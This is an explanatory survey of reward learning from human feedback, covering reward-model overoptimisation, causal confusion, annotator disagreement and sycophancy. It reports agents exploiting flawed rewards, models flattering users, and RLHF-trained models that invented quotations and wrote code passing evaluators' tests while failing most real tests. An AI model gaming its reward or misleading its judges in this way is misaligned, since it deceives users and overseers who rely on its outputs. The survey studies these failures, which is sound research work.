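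Part of the disagreement came from what the annotators were trying to teach. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the annotator penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit when play restarted. Annotators also made random mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons. In tests with artificial mistakes, this rate did little harm in most games but a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

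Even perfect comparisons don't show how much better one clip is than another. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, they didn't show how much more the player earns by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. Partly for this reason, agents trained on the learned reward scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for agents trained on the true score. The agents trained on the true score also had more information, because they received it at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of steps. Even so, agents trained on the learned reward scored higher in *Pong* and *Private Eye*.

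### Rewards that fail a new agent

In all but one of these experiments, the reward model and the agent trained together, with new comparisons arriving throughout. Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used each one to train a new agent from scratch. Having a fully trained reward model from the start should have made the task easier, but the new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The reward model's scores rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

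One cause was timing. A learned reward that tracks the true one over 1,000 steps can still be wrong about exactly when the agent earns reward. If the learned reward arrives slightly too early, for instance, an agent may be able to collect it repeatedly by repeating the moment before scoring, without ever scoring.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what worsens relearning failure, in which a learned reward fails to train a new agent well. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and comparisons from a program that made random errors according to the Bradley–Terry model. They varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice improved the first agent, but new agents trained on its frozen reward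 model did worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the data caused this. An agent that practises a lot soon runs well, so nearly all the comparisons are between clips of good running. The reward model would then learn little about how to get from bad running to good, and every new agent starts out running badly. The effect of extra practice did not appear in their second, much simpler environment.

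Leike and colleagues say that one advantage of a separate reward model is that developers can plug in a more capable agent later. The two sets of frozen-reward experiments show that developers can't safely assume the reward model will still work when they do. Each of those reward models had produced a good agent, but this was evidence only that the reward had been good enough along the path that one agent took, while people or a program kept correcting it. A company that reuses last year's reward model for this year's chatbot would be taking the same risk, although a chatbot starts from a trained language model rather than from random behaviour.

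### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that testing a reward model on comparisons kept out of training can reveal little about whether the model is bad. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot arms by adding different amounts of noise to a good policy, so that the clips ranged from skilled to useless. The reward model had access to everything it needed to work out the true reward. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, and how often a policy succeeded after training on the learned or the true reward.

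| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the training algorithm did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one scored 124.

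In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the clips. A spoon closer to the mouth was better, and in these clips the closer spoon also had the smaller signed distance (positive in front of the face, negative behind it). The reward model learned to give higher rewards for smaller signed distances. This was right for almost every comparison in the data, but the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon reaches the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

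Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the model relies on something that merely accompanies the true cause of the reward. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and on how much force the arm uses, but the model also received the joint speeds as inputs. It learned to reward the speed of one joint, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance. This fix requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, which is feasible for a robot arm with a few measurements but not for the words of an essay.

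The worst-case theorems show that a learned reward with a small average error can still lead to a bad policy, and these results show that this happens in practice. Tien and colleagues did not construct the errors by hand, yet some of their models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

The true reward for a text is unknown, so experiments on language models need a substitute. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward. It was the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons by sampling pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts and always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the comparisons for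 testing. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimised a policy against each proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed. They normalised gold scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero and the standard deviation was one.

They optimised with either PPO, which had no KL penalty in most runs, or best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the original policy unchanged. It draws n responses from that policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

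The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Let $F$ be the fraction of the original policy's responses that a given response outscores. The chance that it wins among $n$ is $nF^{\,n-1}$ times its original probability, and for the winner the average of $\log F$ is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore

$$\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Gao and colleagues measured distance by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The gold score $R$ then followed two simple curves:

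$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the improvement wears off. Here $\beta$ is not the KL penalty weight. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha-2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=2.5$. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches when n is about 1,400.

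| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, so a developer who could see only the proxy would keep drawing responses. With these values, most of the extra sampling is wasted but does little harm. The gold score would not return to zero until $d=5$, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses.

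Reinforcement learning is less restricted because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, so the distance keeps growing. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The gold score under PPO peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, again for illustration, the peak is a gold score of 1.36 at $d=2.72$, which is a KL divergence of 7.4 nats.

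Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the curve still fitted. The curve for reinforcement learning was the best of several they tried, and they say it probably fails close to $d=0$, where its slope would be infinite. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

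Larger proxy reward models gave better results. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same at every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. Because $\beta$ is in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location, a small decrease in $\beta$ moves the peak far. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

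Increasing the policy's size had less effect than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring for developers who optimise a stronger policy against an old reward model, although the experiment compared only two policy sizes.

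Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the original policy, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Its only benefit was to stop the policy's movement sooner, which a developer could also do by ending the training run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the settings they used. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties prevented a collapse in reward. The two results are compatible, because stopping early would also prevent a collapse.

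**Why the gold score falls.** Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in gold score is the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the gain in proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. But the gold score still rises whenever the proxy does, so noise of this kind can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from theory when they blamed overoptimisation on errors that depend on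 quality.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling. That seems to conflict with the results of Tien and colleagues, whose reward models failed completely despite being accurate. A likely explanation is that best-of-n only chooses among responses that the original policy would produce, and these resemble the test comparisons. The robot arms in Tien and colleagues' experiments trained until they were doing things that hardly appeared in the data.

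DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The gold score was the share of answers that GPT-4 judged better than those in the dataset. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Discouraging long answers changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is not the whole problem.

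### Diminishing returns from more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more data helped. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula derived from a simple model.

In their model there is a large stock of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given response suits a prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the policy to move at most $K$ nats from a reference policy that ignores reward. The average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

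$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the limit on movement, a standard inequality about KL divergence gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit on data holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about $2pM$ random draws. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average. The 1 in the formula covers the case where no compared response suits the prompt.

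The logarithm under the square root makes extra data worth very little. Suppose that $p=0.01$ and the policy may move as far as it likes:

- With 600 comparisons, the ceiling is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 13}$, or about $2.3\sigma$.
- With 300,000 comparisons, it is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 6001}$, or about $4.2\sigma$.

Five hundred times as much data less than doubles the ceiling, and another tenfold increase, to 3 million comparisons, would raise it only to about $4.7\sigma$. The formula also suggests letting the policy move no further than $\log(1+2pM)$ nats, which is 2.6 in the first case and 8.7 in the second, because the data can't support any gain beyond that point. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons and a suitable proxy come within a constant factor of the ceiling, even when the comparisons contain Bradley–Terry noise. The result concerns only the ceiling and does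 not predict that the gold score will fall once a policy moves beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ nats.

To test the formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy with noiseless comparisons, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that describes the ideal result of RLHF.

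The evidence for diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker, since a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better with the larger proxies and noiseless comparisons. With noisy comparisons, where about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, the fit of $\sqrt{\log M}$ ranged from 94.7% to 96.3%, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

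The experiment also departs from the theory in an important way, because its evaluation used new responses to new prompts. Read literally, the theoretical model implies that comparisons of other responses would be no help with these. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, and Aouad and colleagues use $p$ as a rough stand-in for how well they do so. They also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied ones. A developer who collected the same number of comparisons on better-chosen responses might do better than the curve suggests.

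### Continued feedback and ensembles

If extra comparisons of the same kind add so little, it matters which responses people compare. The best-supported remedy is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains, so that they cover its current behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 comparisons before the main training and spread the other 6,300 over 50 million steps. In their games, reward hacking persisted only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, an agent sometimes found a loophole and its score dropped for a while, but annotators could mark the new behaviour as bad as soon as it became common.

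Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate what this might be worth for a language model. Suppose that a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than with a single reward model. In the earlier example, with $\beta=0.5$ and $d=2.72$, four stages would raise the gold score from 1.36 to 3.24. This is a calculation from two untested assumptions, and it can't hold for ever, since it would make the gain unlimited as the stages became shorter. It also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so the loss due to random noise in the reward model would remain.

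Continued feedback mainly corrects the policy. The reward models that failed with new agents had received feedback throughout training, and their original agents had done well. A developer who uses continued feedback therefore has reason to trust the policy trained this way, but much less reason to trust the reward model on its own or to reuse it elsewhere.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which is called an ensemble. McKinney and colleagues tested one in a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely left that room, so the data contained little information about the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes gave a very high score to a place there. New agents trained on a single reward model varied widely in performance, and many earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged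 the scores of five reward models, every new agent in 20 runs did at least as well as the first agent. The first agents did about equally well with and without the ensemble, so testing only those agents would have missed the benefit.

Averaging works because separately trained models tend to make different mistakes about unfamiliar situations. It can't remove a mistake that they share. If each model's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the average of $m$ models has an error variance of

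$$v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{m}\right).$$

If each model's error has variance $v$, averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to $0.2v$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to $0.6v$, and adding more models cannot reduce it below $0.5v$. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. If nearly all the clips show a spoon approaching from the front, every model in the ensemble may learn to assign higher reward to a smaller signed distance.

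Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation in language models. Eisenstein and colleagues note in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### A gold model is not a person

All these experiments depend on a true reward that a computer can calculate, which makes the learning problem easier than the real one. The labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model were always consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. Aouad and colleagues added random noise that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but people also make systematic errors, which more data would not average out.

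A gold model may also be unusually easy for a proxy to imitate. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and they list the similarity between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to people. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families, Llama and Qwen. Some evidence from real human choices also agrees with the gold-model experiments. McKinney and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, who found that their reward model for an AI assistant became worse at predicting people's preferences between two responses as its scores for those responses rose.

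Gao and colleagues expect that the curves might not hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Their own policies were too weak to do this.

The main limit is that a gold model's scores count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but they say their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. If a gold model had learned the preference for copied summaries that Ziegler and colleagues' labellers showed, an experiment using it would have counted copying as an improvement.

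## Studies of the people who give the feedback

Except in experiments where the true reward is known, people's judgements are the only evidence of what the reward should be, and even honest, careful judgements can mislead. In 2017, people judged a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. A reward model that perfectly predicted their choices would have trained the hand to move in front of the object instead. People can make similar mistakes when judging text, because a confident or flattering answer can look correct when it isn't.

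### How often judges agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Agreement is lower on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd-workers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and those crowd-workers. The 50 participants in Wu's own study matched the recorded choices 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

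Such a rate corresponds to a specific gap in reward if the same share $p$ of people prefers the more popular response in every pair. Two people picked at random then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives the more popular response a reward that is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ higher.

| Agreement between two people | Share who prefer the popular response | Fitted reward gap |
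|---|---|---|
| 73% | 84% | 1.65 |
| 63% | 75% | 1.13 |
| 56.1% | 67% | 0.73 |

More disagreement means smaller gaps between learned rewards, so the same KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. If 84% of people prefer the popular response in every pair, two people agree about 73% of the time, and no ranking can match individual choices more than 84% of the time. The same agreement rate could arise if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, in which case the limit is 73%. InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4% accurate, which could be close to the limit or about 12 points below it.

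The effect of disagreement on the learned reward depends on its cause. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between the responses' rewards but don't change their order. When people consistently prefer different things, a single reward reflects the majority's preferences, which is the problem of hidden context. Wu cites research in which preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons. A developer can't tell from an agreement rate alone which kind of disagreement a dataset contains.

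The usual accuracy test is also bad at revealing incorrect labels. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some comparisons. Swapping 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap halved when Wu swapped 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

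This difference arises because flipping labels at random shrinks a response's lead without necessarily changing which response is ahead, and accuracy depends only on which is ahead. If 75% of people prefer A and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, A still wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, though its lead in log-odds falls from 1.10 to 0.41. Swapping labels on close calls did far more damage than swapping the same number on clear cases. When Wu swapped half the labels, which left them with no information, the resulting model was no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 responses, but the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of responses increased.

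Asking judges to explain their choices is a weak safeguard, because people can fluently justify a choice they didn't make. Wu's participants chose between two responses and then justified the choice on a second page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed the swap in 9% of the 200 cases. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which claims that Lucifer is a planet. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence that a choice was sound. The experiment doesn't show that the first choices were wrong, since participants could no longer see both responses when they justified them, and 40% showed some sign of awareness at some stage.

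### Errors that preference scores miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but give too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

Hosking and colleagues found that assertive responses distorted people's judgments even when they marked errors directly instead of giving an overall preference. The researchers generated responses that differed in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive ones, and the researchers also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model more assertive. If a developer checks preference data against error reports from similar people, the two may agree because the same confident tone influenced both.

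### Do judges reward agreement with the user?

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of judges rewarding the wrong thing. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. From these features, they predicted which response people had chosen in new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also helped a response, and no single feature changed its chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

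Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic reply to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 drafts, so the test shows how well highly persuasive flattery could do with these judges rather than how often they would prefer ordinary flattery.

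Three years later, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on three datasets. An AI grader scored how much each response agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less |
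|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers, as if they had made the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website that compares chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Some of this preference is deserved. When a user's factual claim was valid, the more agreeable response led by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward from such cases. The results for claims that deserved correction varied widely. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

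Even a slight preference can have a large effect after optimisation. Suppose a response that matches the user's beliefs wins 56% of comparisons with an otherwise equal response, in line with the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ produces the agreeable one about 11 times as often as the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies when a bias in the preference data shifts the model's behaviour.

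Actual training runs don't follow this calculation closely. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, Sharma and colleagues saw two forms of sycophancy increase: feedback that flattered the user's tastes, and repetition of the user's mistakes. But sycophancy was already present when that stage began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin in three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each copy, which let them compare scores before and after preference training in nine cases. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user less often after preference training (48.0% of the time) than after the earlier stage, in which it learned to imitate example answers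 (53.4%).

Training on example answers often changed the models more than the preference training that followed. On a test of whether models validate users who ask for personal advice, the three models scored between 41% and 53% before training on example answers and between 74% and 84% after it. This is good evidence that preferences are not the only source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence that they are harmless. All three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, with no separate reward model, and example answers can also carry preferences if they come from chatbots already trained on preferences. Yang and colleagues also examined only three models, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

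### Users prefer the advice that flatters them

Crowd-workers usually judge answers to other people's questions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when people judge answers to their own requests for advice.

The researchers first gave 11 language models 11,587 descriptions of things that people had done or were considering. The models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal disputes. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases. Another set described deception, illegal acts and other harmful behaviour, which the models endorsed in 47% of cases.

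Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effect on people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to the agreeable or the critical version, so the version caused the differences between the groups.

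| Effect of the agreeable version | Two imagined disputes | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller but still clear for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and had probably already formed an opinion. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

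Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and one of the experiments with imagined disputes, they also trusted the agreeable AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as objective or fair.

These ratings matter for reward learning because RLHF has no other measure of quality. If the same participants had supplied the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit would have given the agreeable reply a higher reward, and training would have produced more such replies. More data of the same kind would only have reinforced this. User satisfaction would have risen, so the developer could not have used it to detect the problem. This has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too sycophantic.

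The experiments also suggest that developers could partly remedy the problem by asking outsiders, rather than the people who receive personal advice, to rate it. The strangers on Reddit had nothing at stake and judged the same disputes differently. But outsiders know less about the situation, and Cheng and colleagues point out that the forum's verdicts may reflect one community's norms. Their studies also lacked a neutral reply for comparison, because participants often read neutral replies as agreement, so the measured differences combine the effects of endorsement and criticism.

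### Wrong answers that people accept

People in a personal dispute have a reason to welcome agreement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead studied judges who had a reason to want the truth, because they were paid more for correct judgements. The study compared the same models before and after training, on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, were given the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers had screened both groups and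 dismissed people who performed badly or cheated.

For the question task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against one of two reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For the programming task, a simple rule rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

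The table shows how accurately people judged the results. The error rate covers all their judgements, and the last column shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate before and after | Wrong outputs accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
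| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the Chatbot Arena reward it fell slightly, by 1.8 points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

Reduced effort doesn't explain this. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before. Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse, depending on the setting. The model's outputs had changed. On the questions, the trained model invented quotations and statistics that sounded relevant and stuck to one side of the argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes argued for both. The trained model's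 programs were harder to read but often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

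### A disputed experiment

Researchers disagree about why the reward was flawed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the question-answering experiment and found that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They traced this to code that cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no passage. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check its answers, so the policy could earn more reward only by sounding more persuasive.

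Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but again shortened the passages for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the problem, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

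*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long source.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour by default. Developers who give their models the necessary information may see accuracy improve instead, as Chandna and colleagues did. But the critique doesn't invalidate the measurements of people. The evaluators had the passage, and arguments optimised to satisfy a reward model without it still fooled them. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of what happens when the reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. That can also happen without a bug,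 when a task is too long or difficult for the judges to check.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), is consistent with these results, though it measured satisfaction rather than people's ability to spot errors. It compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of the model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

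### Whose judgements developers collect

All these results depend on who the judges were. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of OpenAI's evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Cheng and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, whose average age was 38. Neither group resembles the worldwide public that uses chatbots.

Researchers have since built datasets that cover more people. Kirk and colleagues published PRISM in 2024. It links what 1,500 people from 75 countries said about themselves to the ratings they gave in conversations with chatbots. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses so that researchers could study how values differ.

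Community Alignment, which had a more diverse group of judges, showed almost no preference for agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not conclude that diversity was the cause. The three datasets in their study also differ in their questions, responses and instructions. A visitor to Chatbot Arena picks the answer they personally like, whereas an annotator for Community Alignment may treat the task as a question about values. The effect of the stakes also varied between datasets. As the user's claim became more consequential, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. To separate the effect of the judges from that of the other differences, researchers would have to give different groups the same responses and instructions.

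A wider range of judges would solve only part of the problem. Developers could see where groups disagree, but fitting one reward to all of them would still average out the disagreement. People from every country might also find the same invented quotation convincing.

### Experts, AI assistance and more time

Developers can also try to improve each judgement. The simplest method is to combine several people's answers, which Sharma and colleagues suggest as one way to reduce sycophancy. This works if individuals are right more often than not. For example, if five judges are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators were right only 41.5% of the time after the model was trained on the task-specific reward. The majority of five such judges would be right 34% of the time if they judged independently and all questions were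 equally hard.

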